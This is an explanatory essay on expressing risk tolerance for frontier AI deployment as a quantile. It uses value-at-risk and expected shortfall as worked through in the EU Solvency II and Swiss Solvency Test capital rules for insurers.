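# Stating risk tolerance as a quantile in decisions to deploy frontier AI models

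## What a quantile risk tolerance says

A quantile risk tolerance requires losses over a given period to stay within a set amount with at least a stated probability. Financial regulators write such limits into law. European insurers, for instance, must hold enough capital to survive all but the worst year in 200. For AI models, a developer or regulator could set a level of harm and a yearly probability of exceeding it, and allow a release only if the estimated probability was lower.

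Developers of frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models of the day, already publish frontier safety frameworks, which set out how they will assess and limit severe risks, such as help with biological weapons or large cyberattacks. These frameworks matter most for deployment decisions, which cover whether to release a model, to whom, and with what safeguards. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) point out in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* that a company making such a decision necessarily accepts some risk. They give the example of a release that adds 0.01% to the risk of a malicious actor acquiring a biological weapon. Yet companies did not appear at the time to have clear limits on the likelihood and severity of harm they would accept. Whether a framework should state such a limit as a number depends partly on what the number would mean, which is less obvious than it seems.

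### Losses, quantiles and the tail

A loss distribution lists the possible losses over a fixed period with the probability of each. The loss can be money, deaths or any other harm that fits on a scale. Write L for next year's loss, and suppose that next year is equally likely to be any one of 1,000 imagined years:

| Loss in the year | Number of years | Probability of a loss this large or smaller |
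|---|---|---|
| 0 | 990 | 99.0% |
| 10 | 5 | 99.5% |
| 100 | 4 | 99.9% |
| 10,000 | 1 | 100% |

A quantile is a point on the scale of losses, namely the smallest loss that a chosen share of the years stay within. That share is the quantile level, p. Value-at-risk (VaR) is the financial name for a quantile of the loss distribution over a stated period:

VaR(p) = the smallest x for which P(L ≤ x) ≥ p

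The 99.5% VaR is the loss in the first row where the right-hand column reaches 99.5%, which is 10. The loss is 10 or less in 995 of the years and more than 10 in the other five. By definition, a limit on a quantile is a limit on the probability of exceeding an amount, so "the 99.5% VaR is at most 10" means the same as "the chance of losing more than 10 in a year is at most 0.5%".

Replacing "at least" in the definition with "strictly greater than" changes the quantile here from 10 to 100. Acerbi and Tasche (2002), in *On the coherence of Expected Shortfall*, call these the lower and upper quantiles. They adopt the lower one, as above, but grant that no definition of VaR is the obvious one. Their earlier paper, *Expected Shortfall* (2001), describes VaR in plain language as the minimum loss in the worst cases. Taken literally, that also gives 100, since the smallest loss in the five worst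 years is 100. These definitions all agree for a smooth distribution, but rare disasters produce lumpy ones, so a drafter who leaves out the convention can be wrong by a factor of ten.

If the worst loss rises from 10,000 to a million, the 99.5% VaR is still 10, because losses are still 10 or less in 995 of the 1,000 years. A stricter level does not necessarily help, since the 99.9% VaR also stays the same, at 100. VaR marks where the tail (the rare, severe end of the distribution) begins, and it does not depend on how bad the losses in the tail are. Even when the worst loss is 10,000, the average loss across all 1,000 years is 10.45, which is more than the 99.5% VaR.

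Expected shortfall (ES) is the average loss in the outcomes beyond the quantile level. At 99.5% those are the five worst years, so

ES(99.5%) = (4 × 100 + 10,000) / 5 = 2,080

With a worst loss of a million, ES becomes 200,080. The general formula averages the VaR over every level from p upwards:

ES(p) = 1/(1 − p) × ∫ VaR(u) du, for u from p to 1

The integral also works when the level splits a group of equal losses. At a level of 99.2%, the tail contains eight years, including three of the five with a loss of 10, so ES is (3 × 10 + 4 × 100 + 10,000) / 8, or about 1,304. Acerbi and Tasche proved that ES defined this way changes continuously with the level, whereas VaR can jump. In the example, raising the level from 99.5% to 99.51% increases VaR from 10 to 100 and ES from 2,080 to about 2,120.

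Their main complaint about VaR is that it is not sub-additive, which means that the VaR of a whole can be more than the sum of the VaRs of its parts. Suppose that each of two AI models has, independently, a 0.4% chance a year of causing a loss of 100. Each has a 99.5% VaR of zero, because its chance of causing a loss is below 0.5%. The chance that at least one of them causes a loss is about 0.8%, so the 99.5% VaR of the pair is 100. Two releases could therefore each pass a test that they fail together. The ES of each is 80 and the ES of the pair is about 100, which is less than the sum of 160.

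ES is harder to estimate than VaR, however. In the 1,000-year example, a single year supplies 10,000 of the 10,400 that go into the average, so ES is about as uncertain as the figure for that year. VaR requires only a count of how many years lie beyond a point.

### Two meanings of "confidence level"

So far we have assumed that the distribution is known exactly. In practice someone has to estimate it, which introduces a second percentage, often with the same name as the first.

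European insurance law requires insurers to hold capital equal to a one-year VaR "subject to a confidence level of 99,5 %" (Article 101, as reproduced in *Calculation of the Solvency Capital Requirement* by EIOPA, the EU's insurance authority). Here "confidence level" means the quantile level, which doesn't depend on how certain anyone is about the probabilities. It was 99.5% in the table above, where the probabilities were known exactly. In safety assessment, the same phrase usually describes how sure an assessor is that a true probability lies below a stated figure. This estimate confidence would be 100% for the table.

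*On The Quantitative Definition of Risk* (Kaplan and Garrick, 1981) uses "frequency" for the result of repeated trials, which may be imaginary, and "probability" for a state of knowledge. If we could take the same course of action a great many times, we could plot a curve showing how often damage of each size or worse occurs. Since nobody has run the trials, the analyst does not know which curve is the true one, and draws a family of them, each with a degree of confidence attached. If the 90% curve gives a frequency of f for damage of x or more, the analyst is 90% confident that such damage occurs no more often than f.

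A regulator might plausibly tolerate at most a 1 in 10,000 chance a year of harm greater than X, held with 95% confidence. The 1 in 10,000 sets the quantile level at 99.99%, so the one-year 99.99% VaR must be X or below. The 95% is estimate confidence, which depends on the assessor's evidence. More testing or better data could raise it without making the model any safer. New safeguards could also reduce the probability of harm while leaving the assessor as unsure as before.

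A single confidence percentage doesn't show how high the probability could be in the remaining cases, just as VaR doesn't show how large the losses beyond its threshold could be. Suppose an assessor is 95% sure that the yearly probability is 1 in 20,000 and gives the remaining 5% to its being 1 in 100. This meets the tolerance. But Kaplan and Garrick note that averaging over the family of curves gives the overall probability, and here the average is 0.95 × 0.00005 + 0.05 × 0.01, or about 1 in 1,800. That is more than five times the stated limit, and nearly all of it comes from the 5% case. A drafter could avoid this by limiting the average probability instead, but the result would then depend heavily on how the assessor treats the unlikely bad case.

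Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, concede that confidence in a probabilistic claim "can be confusing", and offer the analogy of a weather forecaster who predicts sun and whose past predictions of sun have failed one time in 20. The 95% confidence describes the forecasting process rather than the forecast itself. A developer can claim with weak support that a model poses no cyber risk, or with stronger support that the probability of harm above some number of dollars or lives is no more than Z%. Strong support is hard to get for either claim. In a seven-component fragment of a safety case (a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe), they needed 99.3% confidence in each component to reach 95% overall, assuming that the components were independent and all had to hold. Other argument structures might require less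 confidence in each component.

Some existing rules include both kinds of number. For nuclear waste disposal, *Containment requirements* (2006), in the US Code of Federal Regulations, limits radioactive releases over 10,000 years. The chance of exceeding a tabulated quantity must be less than one in 10, and the chance of exceeding ten times that quantity must be less than one in 1,000. These are quantile levels of 90% and 99.9%, and the second limit partly constrains the tail beyond the first. For the Waste Isolation Pilot Plant, a repository in New Mexico, the companion section *Results of performance assessments* (2006) requires the applicant to draw many values for the site's uncertain features, compute a risk curve for each draw, and demonstrate "at least a 95 percent level of statistical confidence" that the mean curve meets the limits.

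This 95% is narrower than the estimate confidence in the AI example. It covers the error from averaging a finite number of curves, which can be reduced by having a computer draw more. It does not cover the possibility that the modellers chose the wrong ranges or left out a process. The regulators relied on judgement for that, since the containment rule requires only a "reasonable expectation" of compliance, on the grounds that proof in the ordinary sense is not available over 10,000 years. An AI rule that required "95% confidence" would have to specify which of these sources of error the figure covers.

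### Appetites, tolerances and thresholds

The terms for these limits are not used consistently. Risk appetite is the broadest. The Financial Stability Board, the international body that coordinates financial regulators, defines it in *Principles for An Effective Risk Appetite Framework* (2013) as the aggregate level and types of risk an institution is willing to assume in pursuit of its objectives. For example, a bank might say that it will lend to small firms but stay out of commodity trading. A risk tolerance is more specific. It is the maximum likelihood and severity of harm that an organisation or regulator will accept. However, the Financial Stability Board avoids the term "risk tolerance" because authors use it in different senses, and *Framing Risk* (2023), from the US standards agency NIST, defines it as an organisation's readiness to bear risk to achieve its objectives. NIST's framework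 for AI does not prescribe a tolerance, and leaves organisations to define a reasonable one where no established guideline exists.

A risk threshold applies a risk tolerance to a decision. It sets a limit in terms of likelihood and severity, and the decision-maker compares a risk estimate with it. Koessler and colleagues give the example of a cap, in percentage points, on how far a model may raise the likelihood that cybercriminals cause a certain amount of economic damage. A capability threshold is a limit on what the model can do. *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, mentions a model able to give clear instructions for synthesising a lethal and transmissible pathogen. Capability is a proxy for risk, which also depends on how many people want to do harm, what other resources they have, and how well society has prepared.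 A model available to anyone with a browser therefore poses a different risk from the same model offered only to a few vetted laboratories.

A threshold's name doesn't reliably show which kind it is. Koessler and colleagues observe that OpenAI's 2023 framework defined its "risk thresholds" by model capabilities. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) found that criteria for acceptable risk in frontier AI most often take the form of capability thresholds, which makes safeguards harder to calibrate because nothing ties them to a concrete harm. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes the usual arrangement as "if-then commitments", in which the company applies a given response if a model reaches a certain capability.

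Such a framework can still be based on a probability. Koessler and colleagues distinguish two uses of a risk threshold. In direct use, the risk estimate itself feeds into the decision to release. In indirect use, a company sets the risk threshold, maps the pathways from capabilities to harm, and then looks for the capability at which estimated risk would cross the threshold. That capability becomes the trigger, and staff need only test for it. In 2024 they preferred indirect use, mainly because estimates of AI risk were so unreliable. An outsider can check the reasoning only if the company publishes the probability it started from.

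Few developers seem to state a quantitative risk tolerance. At the 2024 AI summit in Seoul, 16 companies promised to set thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable, but they could base these on capabilities, risk estimates or other factors. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) reported that nobody had published an authoritative and universally accepted set of thresholds. According to *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026), thresholds are often impossible to compare or audit, so a company can justify its own pace of release while claiming commitments similar to its competitors'. Graders have begun to look for a quantitative tolerance. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) awards marks for one, ideally stated as an X% chance of a given number of deaths or amount of economic damage. It gave one developer zero because the developer's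 framework contained numerical risk scores but never said which score was too high.

To state its risk tolerance in full, a framework would have to specify a severity, a period, a quantile level and a level of confidence in the estimate, as well as whether losses beyond the quantile are also limited. The experience of other industries can help answer whether developers or regulators should commit to all of this when the underlying probabilities are so hard to estimate.

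## The European insurance rule: capital for a 1-in-200-year loss

Insurers collect premiums now and pay claims later, sometimes decades later, so their customers need some assurance that the money will be there. Solvency II, the EU's regime for supervising insurers, has expressed that assurance as a quantile since January 2016. *Directive 2009/138/EC of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2009) requires each insurer to calculate a Solvency Capital Requirement and hold at least that amount in own funds, which are roughly its assets minus its liabilities. Under Article 101, the requirement equals the 99.5% VaR of the own funds over one year. Suppose an insurer has assets of €1,100 million and liabilities of €1,000 million, so its own funds are about €100 million. If the 99.5% VaR of those funds is €80 million, the insurer meets the requirement with a solvency ratio of about 125%.

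The article also requires the calculation to cover all quantifiable risks, assume that the insurer carries on trading, and include the new business it expects to write over the next 12 months. For existing business, the calculation covers only unexpected losses, because the liabilities already allow for expected ones. Claims that fall due after the one-year period also count. A pension promise payable in 2060, for example, is included because a change in its estimated value this year changes this year's own funds.

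### Where 99.5% came from

The EU's earlier rules, which dated from the 1970s, set capital requirements using fixed ratios. *Developing a New Insurance Solvency Regime in the European Union* (O'Brien, 2006) gives the main ones. A life insurer needed capital of about 4% of its liabilities plus 0.3% of the extra sums payable on death, and a non-life insurer needed 16–18% of its claims or 23–26% of its premiums, whichever was greater. These ratios largely ignored what the insurer had invested in. They also gave life insurers a reason to understate their liabilities, because doing so lowered the requirement.

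The UK replaced them first, after Equitable Life, its fourth-largest life insurer in 1997, nearly collapsed. At the end of 2004 the Financial Services Authority (FSA), then the UK regulator, introduced a formula for non-life insurers. It applied a separate factor to each kind of asset and business, such as 3.5% of bonds, 16% of shares, 10% of private motor premiums and 32% of space and satellite premiums. The factors came from work by the consultancy Watson Wyatt. O'Brien reports that the FSA designed the formula to be consistent with 99.5% confidence that an insurer would survive one year, which the FSA considered broadly equivalent to a BBB credit rating, the lowest investment grade.

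The FSA also required every insurer to assess its own capital needs. It asked for results at 99.5% over one year so that they would be consistent between firms, according to the announcement carried by Mondo Visione. For that purpose, using the same level mattered more than which level it was. Slater (2005) of Watson Wyatt explained to actuaries in *Individual capital assessments* that insurers could also use a longer period with a higher probability of failure.

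The International Actuarial Association's *A Global Framework for Insurer Solvency Assessment* (2004) had recommended a period of about one year and a high level of confidence "such as 99%", slightly below the European rule's 99.5%. Its working party considered the role of rating agencies and their large stock of default data, and warned that very conservative requirements would drive capital out of insurance.

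In February 2004, the European Commission's discussion paper *Solvency II* offered national experts four probabilities of ruin: 1 in 100, 1 in 200, 1 in 500 and 1 in 1,000. Officials called the choice "the major policy issue" and wanted more analysis before proposing anything, but they leaned towards 1 in 200 because the Netherlands, the UK and Australia had applied it and because it broadly implied that insurers would be of BBB quality. By July 2005 it was the Commission's working hypothesis. In 2006, O'Brien wrote that it would be useful to see research on whether a 0.5% probability of ruin and a one-year horizon were optimal, but acknowledged that a cost-benefit analysis would be very demanding.

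The European Commission's *Solvency II Impact Assessment Report* (2007), published two years after the working hypothesis, gave a fuller justification. It compared 0.5% with a "more onerous" and a "less onerous" standard, without specifying a number for either. A stricter standard would protect policyholders better but raise insurers' costs and make them less competitive with foreign insurers, and a looser one would do the reverse. The Commission concluded that 0.5% struck an appropriate balance.

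By then officials also had evidence that the industry could afford it. In a 2006 trial covering 24 countries, the draft requirement for non-life insurers was 2.5 to 4.5 times the old one, though much of the increase disappeared after accounting for new ways of valuing assets and liabilities. Insurers as a whole could meet the draft requirements without raising money, although some small non-life firms could not. The Commission cautioned that the trial had mainly tested the design of the formula and that its results on how much capital insurers would need were provisional.

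The original reasons on record were precedent and credit ratings, and the argument about balance came later. None of these reasons involves deriving 0.5% from the harm a failed insurer causes, or weighing that harm against the cost of the capital. A similar argument could have supported 0.4% or 1%.

The comparison with ratings is also loose. The EU's detailed rules include a table of default probabilities, reproduced by Better Regulation, for calculating the risk that an insurer's trading partners fail. The table assigns 0.24% a year to BBB and 1.2% to the level below. An insurer that holds exactly its required capital has a 0.5% chance of ruin, which falls between the two. Under the same rules, an unrated insurer needs a solvency ratio of 122% to receive the BBB probability. The early papers made the comparison only "broadly" or "roughly", and default rates vary with the period and firms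 sampled, but on the EU's later figures a BBB standard would have been nearer 1 in 400.

The International Association of Insurance Supervisors has since followed this precedent, using the same level and period in its global standard for large international groups. The IAIS's *ICS calibration document* (2024) gives the standard's parameters.

### From share prices to a capital charge

An insurer can calculate its requirement with a standard formula or, if its supervisor approves, with its own internal model. The formula prescribes a shock for each type of risk. The insurer calculates how much each shock would reduce its own funds, then combines the results. Each shock is supposed to represent a 1-in-200-year event, so the formula's designers had to decide, for example, how far share prices fall in the worst year in 200.

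That task went to CEIOPS, the committee of European supervisors that preceded EIOPA. For shares listed in developed countries, CEIOPS's *Solvency II Calibration Paper* (2010) used the MSCI World index from 1973 to 2009. It calculated the return over every one-year window, moving the window forward a day at a time, and estimated the 99.5% VaR in two ways. One assumed that annual returns follow a normal distribution. The average return was 7.43% and the standard deviation 18.16%, and a normal variable has a 0.5% chance of falling more than 2.576 standard deviations below its average, so

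7.43% − 2.576 × 18.16% ≈ −39%

The other method made no assumption about shape and simply took the return that 0.5% of the windows fell below, a loss of 44%. CEIOPS concluded that the normal distribution understated the risk, because large falls had been more common than it predicts. The regional indices gave a wider spread:

| Index | 99.5% VaR assuming a normal distribution | 99.5% VaR from the observed windows |
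|---|---|---|
| World | 39% | 44% |
| Americas | 38% | 42% |
| Europe | 43% | 53% |
| Pacific | 81% | 39% |

In the Pacific, the normal assumption overstated the risk because the large standard deviation came mostly from gains, which reached 144% in one window. A European insurer that held mainly European shares might reasonably have wanted the 53% figure. CEIOPS used the world index, which fell 52% in its worst window, and settled on a shock of 45%. A majority of its members supported this, a minority preferred 39%, and one member state wanted 32%, the figure from an earlier trial.

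The Commission's final rules set the shock at 39%, the minority's figure. This matches the normal-distribution estimate that CEIOPS had rejected as too low. The shock falls short of the 99.5% level on the observed windows, but it is legally part of a 99.5% requirement.

Judgement played a larger part for other investments. CEIOPS found that the 99.5th-percentile loss was 69% for private equity, 64% for emerging markets, 59% for commodities and 23% for hedge funds. It thought the private equity figure was probably too high and the hedge fund figure too low, and it proposed a single shock of 55% for the whole group. The final rules set the shock at 49%.

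The directive then raises the shock by up to 10 percentage points when share prices are high compared with their recent average, and lowers it by up to 10 when they are low. Without this adjustment, a crash could force many insurers to sell shares at once and push prices down further. After a large fall, the 39% shock can become 29%. Under a normal distribution with the average and standard deviation above, the probability of a fall of more than 29% is about 2.2%, or 1 in 45. The lower shock might still be a 1-in-200 event if a second crash is less likely soon after a first, but CEIOPS justified the adjustment mainly by its effect on markets. CEIOPS also saw a moral hazard, because insurers that expected relief in a crash might buy too many shares beforehand.

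The final step combines the charges. If an insurer has €100 million of listed shares and no other market risk, its market charge is €39 million. Suppose that its charge for non-life insurance risk is also €39 million. Simply adding them would assume that both disasters always strike together. The formula instead uses a correlation, which the directive fixes at 0.25 for this pair:

√(39² + 39² + 2 × 0.25 × 39 × 39) ≈ €61.7 million

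With a correlation of 0.5, the total would be €67.5 million. The formula is exact if the losses jointly follow a normal distribution, but CEIOPS had just shown that this distribution describes share prices poorly. The International Actuarial Association had also warned that risks often become more closely related in extreme events, which are the events the requirement is meant to cover. A correlation estimated from ordinary years could therefore make the total too low, even if each separate charge were right.

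Errors in the formula's individual shocks may cancel out, so the accuracy of the total matters more than that of any one shock. But when EIOPA reviewed the formula, the mutual insurers' association AMICE (2018) complained that EIOPA's consultation paper did not assess whether the formula as a whole still met the 99.5% confidence level over 12 months.

### The missing 200 years

Frezal (2017), in *Insurance Regulation*, argues that nobody can measure a 1-in-200-year loss, because no stable record of that length exists. Cars, apartment blocks, electricity and modern legal systems have all arrived in the past 200 years, and many insurers have only about 15 years of usable data. Analysts fit a curve to perhaps ten observations and read off its 99.5% point. Frezal thinks such data are informative about small fluctuations but not about catastrophic losses.

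The share price data are far better than that, but they cover only about 36 separate years, from 1973 to 2009. If the years are independent, the chance that at least one of them includes a loss as bad as the true 1-in-200-year loss is 1 − 0.995³⁶, or about 17%. The record therefore probably doesn't contain the event that the regulator is trying to measure. If it does, the regulator can't tell from the record alone whether such a year comes once in 200 years or once in 36.

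Moving the window a day at a time produces more than 9,000 annual returns, but neighbouring windows share nearly all their days. CEIOPS's ten worst windows all ended between late October 2008 and early March 2009, so they come from a single crisis. CEIOPS acknowledged that overlap could distort the results but accepted this to use as much data as possible. *Solvency II Calibrations* (2016) argues that the resulting equity parameters are spurious and highly erratic, and notes that equity risk makes up about a quarter of the requirement, more than any other component.

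A formula can extend the curve beyond the data, but the data do not determine which formula to use. Frezal gives the example of a stock market that has fallen by half. Panic might then drive it down by 80%, which would put a bump in the far tail of the distribution. Or the authorities might suspend trading and inject money, so that larger falls never happen. Both outcomes are consistent with the same history of smaller falls, but they imply very different capital requirements.

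The International Actuarial Association had conceded part of this before Solvency II existed. It wrote that many aspects of risk are poorly understood, especially extreme events "for which little history exists", and that internal models can at best approximate reality. It recommended sophisticated measures only for important risks, and only where there was sound theory, reliable data and skilled staff. For important risks with no agreed method of assessment, it preferred a simple measure. It also said that supervisors should deal with some risks by reviewing the firm's management instead of by calculation, and that capital was the second line of defence after good risk management.

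Frezal's conclusion is too sweeping for some kinds of insurance. A company that insures a million cars learns a good deal from a few years of claims, and doesn't need 200 years of its own records, because most accidents are independent of one another and their total varies within fairly narrow limits. The objection is much stronger for market crashes, pandemics and changes in the law, which affect many policies or investments at once and are also the events most likely to ruin an insurer.

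Frezal reports that defenders of the calculations call them imperfect but better than nothing. They are partly right. A shared method lets a supervisor compare firms and requires an insurer to hold more capital when it buys riskier assets, even if the true probability of ruin is 1 in 80 or 1 in 500. These benefits support using 99.5% as a convention, but they don't support telling the public that insurers can survive the worst year in 200. Frezal wants researchers to state their margins of error, but Article 101 sets a quantile level without requiring insurers to state how confident they are in the estimate.

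The shock for falling interest rates, for example, was a percentage of the current rate, so it was very small when rates were already low. In 2010, CEIOPS noted that a 34% cut to a ten-year rate of 2% leaves 1.32%. It thought this was probably too mild for a 1-in-200 event and suggested a minimum fall of one percentage point. The final rules left out that minimum and set the 1-in-200 fall in a negative rate at zero. European rates then went negative and continued to fall, but the rule stayed in place for several years. According to Financial Institutions News, EIOPA's *Second set of Advice on SII DR Review* (2018) recommended a new calibration because the existing one was not effective at low rates and did not allow for negative ones.

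### Models that insurers build themselves

The standard formula may not suit a large insurer with unusual risks. An internal model can reflect the insurer's business more closely, but it also gives the insurer more influence over its own capital requirement. The 2007 impact assessment acknowledged "considerable subjectivity" in the design, parameters and data of such models, and predicted that checking them would require more supervisors with more actuarial knowledge.

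The directive makes approval of an insurer's model depend on several tests. Under the use test, the insurer must show that the model plays an important role in how it manages risk and makes decisions. This guards against a firm running its business on one model and showing the regulator a more favorable one. Statistical quality standards require sound methods and accurate, complete and appropriate data. The calibration test concerns the 99.5% level, though the directive lets a firm use a different period or risk measure, such as ES, if policyholders receive equivalent protection. Supervisors may also require an insurer to run its model on a benchmark portfolio or with outside data, and compare the results with accepted market practice.

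For profit and loss attribution, the insurer must explain at least once a year where each major business unit's profits and losses came from, and show how the risk categories in its model account for them. If a unit lost €30 million for a reason that appears nowhere in the model, the model is incomplete. Even fairly common losses can reveal such gaps, so the insurer can find faults long before a 1-in-200-year loss occurs. For validation, the insurer regularly compares the model's results with experience and reviews whether its specification is still appropriate. The insurer must also document the model's design and the circumstances in which the model does not work well.

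A supervisor can impose a capital add-on, an extra amount on top of the calculated requirement, if it finds that a firm's risks differ significantly from the assumptions behind the firm's model or the standard formula. Serious governance failings can also justify an add-on. The supervisor must review it at least once a year, and the directive treats it as an exceptional measure that should end when the firm fixes the problem. In effect, a supervisor can raise the requirement without having a better model.

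Whether insurers choose methods to make themselves look more solvent is harder to establish. Grochola and Schluetter (2023) point to evidence that banks choose and calibrate risk models to improve their reported position, and note that Solvency II gives insurers many more options than the bank rules give banks. They studied the market risks of 49 listed insurers, using daily market prices and the companies' solvency reports for 2016 to 2020. The optional adjustments for long-term business, which mostly change how an insurer values its liabilities, raised reported solvency ratios substantially. Less solvent insurers were especially likely to use them. Larger insurers used internal models more often, especially for risks they had already hedged well.

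Firms seem to use their discretion over the optional adjustments where they most need it. The pattern for internal models is more ambiguous. An insurer that models only its well-hedged risks, and leaves the others to the standard formula, will tend to lower its total capital requirement. But Solvency II was meant to let insurers hold less capital if they managed their risks well, and hedging a risk reduces it. A lower requirement by itself is therefore not evidence of manipulation. To show manipulation, a researcher would need to know the firm's true risk, which is in dispute.

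### The ladder of intervention

An insurer breaches the rule when its own funds drop below the requirement. A moderate loss or a decision to take more risk could cause this, even without a 1-in-200 loss. Supervisors can then act while the company still has money. The directive also sets a lower limit, the Minimum Capital Requirement, and the supervisors' response becomes more severe as own funds fall toward it. EU officials call this the ladder of supervisory intervention.

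The minimum corresponds to an 85% VaR over one year, so an insurer that holds only that much capital has about a 15% chance of losing it all within the year. Officials wanted a simpler calculation for the minimum because a supervisor who closes an insurer may have to defend the decision in court. If the minimum were just a percentage of the main requirement, judges would have to check every assumption behind the full calculation. The industry favoured the percentage because it was cheap to calculate and kept the minimum a sensible distance from the main requirement. The directive combines the two approaches. It sets the minimum with a simple formula based on premiums, liabilities and similar quantities, but requires the result to lie between 25% and 45% of the main requirement and above a fixed sum in euros.

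For an insurer with a main requirement of €80 million and a minimum of €28 million, the ladder works as follows:

| Own funds | What the insurer must do | What the supervisor can do |
|---|---|---|
| Above €80 million | Report regularly | Review the firm, and impose an add-on if necessary |
| €28 million to €80 million | Submit a recovery plan within two months and comply again within six | Extend the deadline by three months, and restrict the use of assets in exceptional cases |
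| Below €28 million | Submit a short-term finance scheme within one month and restore the minimum within three | Restrict the use of assets, and withdraw authorisation if the scheme is clearly inadequate or fails |

The insurer can comply again by raising capital or by reducing its risks, for example by selling shares it holds or buying reinsurance. If EIOPA declares an exceptional adverse situation that affects a significant part of the market, such as a crash, supervisors can extend the six-month deadline by up to seven years. Legislators relaxed the rule for times when many insurers would breach it together, as they did with the adjustment to the equity shock. No such extension applies to the minimum. If an insurer falls below it and does not recover in time, the supervisor must withdraw its authorisation.

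This makes the requirement enforceable, because a court can check whether own funds are below €80 million on a given date but could not check whether the chance of ruin is above 0.5%. However, the legal consequences depend on the calculated number, so the accuracy of the calculation limits how well they can protect policyholders.

### What 20 years without a breach can show

It might seem that time would eventually reveal a bad model. Suppose an insurer's model is correct, so that each year there is a 0.5% chance of a loss above the 99.5% VaR, and that the years are independent. The chance of no such loss in 20 years is

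0.995²⁰ ≈ 90%

Now suppose that the model is wrong and that its supposed 99.5% figure is really a 98% VaR. Losses above it are four times as likely as they should be, at 1 in 50 a year. The chance of a clean record is still

0.98²⁰ ≈ 67%

A supervisor who sees 20 clean years has therefore learned very little. If the supervisor initially thought the two possibilities equally likely, the record raises the probability that the model is correct from 50% to about 58%. A model that was really at 98% would have less than a 5% chance of a clean record only after 149 years. By then even a correct model would be more likely than not to have had at least one breach.

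A breach is more informative but still not conclusive. The chance of exactly one breach in 20 years is about 9% with the correct model and 27% with the faulty one. The insurer could fairly say that 1-in-200 events do happen, and could probably point to something unusual about the year. An annual rule provides one test a year, whereas banks that calculate a VaR for each trading day get about 250.

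Supervisors could pool data from many insurers to test their models. The 2007 impact assessment gives two interpretations of the standard: a particular insurer fails once in 200 years, or one insurer in 200 fails each year. Under the second, 100 insurers over 20 years provide 2,000 observations, with about ten breaches expected if the models are correct and 40 if their capital figures all cover losses with only 98% probability. Supervisors could easily tell these cases apart if the firms were independent. But insurers own similar shares and bonds and insure against the same storms, so one bad year could produce dozens of breaches and the next 19 years none. For shared risks, pooling adds little information beyond what a single firm provides.

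Counting insurer failures would also be misleading. Many insurers hold well over the required capital, and one with a solvency ratio of 200% can lose far more than its 99.5% VaR and stay in business. Others fail through fraud or mismanagement that the models were not designed to cover. A fair test would compare each year's loss with the VaR calculated at the start of that year, although this is harder when a firm sells assets or buys reinsurance during the year.

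Supervisors can test the middle of the distribution much more easily than the far tail. A loss at least as large as the model's 1-in-5 loss should occur in about four years out of 20, and if it occurs in 12, the model is almost certainly wrong. Validation and profit and loss attribution can provide this kind of evidence. But a model can get ordinary years right and the far tail badly wrong, so passing these tests does not establish the 99.5% figure. As Frezal objected, that figure still depends on the assumptions that link ordinary years to the far tail.

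### The same number after the reforms

The EU and the UK have both revised their regimes since Brexit but kept the 99.5% VaR over one year. Their reforms mostly change other parts of the calculation. The EU's 2025 amending directive, which applies from 30 January 2027, widens the adjustment to the equity shock from 10 to 13 percentage points, so the shock for listed shares can fall to 26% after a crash. The accompanying detailed rules replace the interest rate shock with one that works for low and negative rates.

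Both reforms also reduce the risk margin, an amount that insurers add to the best estimate of their liabilities so that another company would be willing to take on those liabilities. The calculation depends on an assumed annual cost of capital, which the EU is lowering from 6% to 4.75%. The UK had already cut it to 4% at the end of 2023, with a further reduction for long-term obligations. Suppose the insurer in the earlier example, with own funds of €100 million and a requirement of €80 million, has liabilities that include a risk margin of €20 million. If a reform cuts the margin to €8 million, own funds rise to €112 million and the solvency ratio rises from 125% to 140%, although the insurer's assets, its promises to customers and the quantile level have not changed.

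The UK's remaining changes took effect on 31 December 2024. They simplify the requirements for approving internal models and give the regulator more discretion. The regulator can now approve a model with known shortcomings if it adds safeguards, such as a capital add-on. Under the earlier rules, it strictly could not approve a model that failed any of the many requirements, even if the failure made little difference to the result.

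Lobbying has focused on the same inputs. In its *Response to EC Solvency II better regulation consultation*, Insurance Europe asks for a smaller risk margin, lighter treatment of shares held for the long term, and changes to individual calibrations, such as the one for expenses. Each of these could change how much capital an insurer needs or has available without changing the 99.5% confidence level in Article 101.

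## The Swiss insurance rule: averaging the losses beyond the quantile

Switzerland designed its own capital rule for insurers while the EU was still debating Solvency II. Like Solvency II, the Swiss Solvency Test looks one year ahead, but it uses expected shortfall at 99% instead of VaR at 99.5%. An insurer must hold enough capital to cover the average loss in the worst 1% of years, so the requirement depends on how large those losses are.

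The regulator at the time, the Federal Office of Private Insurance, began the project in 2003, after falling share prices and bond yields had weakened several insurers. The Swiss Federal Office of Private Insurance's *White Paper of the Swiss Solvency Test* (2004) sets out the aim. Even in an unlikely situation, such as one with a probability of 1%, an insurer should on average have enough left for another company to take over its policies. As under Solvency II, a risk margin compensates that company. Leaving out discounting, the requirement is

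target capital = ES(99%) of the one-year loss + risk margin

If the ES is 80 million francs and the risk margin is 20 million, the insurer needs 100 million. In an average year among the worst 1%, it loses 80 million and can hand the remaining 20 million to its successor. In a worse year than that, policyholders may lose money.

The Federal Office of Private Insurance expected real losses to include a few very large, improbable ones, and wanted a measure that accounted for their size. It adopted ES, the one-year period and the explicit risk margin from the International Actuarial Association's recommendations. Its *Technical document on the Swiss Solvency Test* (2006) adds that ES is more stable than VaR in practice and has useful mathematical properties.

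The office gave less justification for the 99%. Its white paper used 1% as an example and left the level to the supervisor, who could accept a lower one for some firms, such as specialist credit insurers. According to the technical document, a 1% event is a once-a-century event only if the risk stays the same for 100 years, which is true of meteorite impacts but not of neck injuries in road traffic.

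### Coherence and the two loans

The main mathematical property is coherence. Artzner, Delbaen and colleagues (1999), in *Coherent Measures of Risk*, proposed four conditions that a measure of risk should meet. If X and Y are losses and ρ is the capital that the measure requires, the conditions are:

| Condition | Formula | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Monotonicity | If X ≤ Y in every outcome, ρ(X) ≤ ρ(Y) | A position that never loses more needs no more capital |
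| Cash additivity | ρ(X − c) = ρ(X) − c | Adding c in cash lowers the requirement by c |
| Positive homogeneity | ρ(kX) = kρ(X) for k ≥ 0 | Doubling a position doubles its requirement |
| Subadditivity | ρ(X + Y) ≤ ρ(X) + ρ(Y) | Combining two positions needs no more capital than holding them apart |

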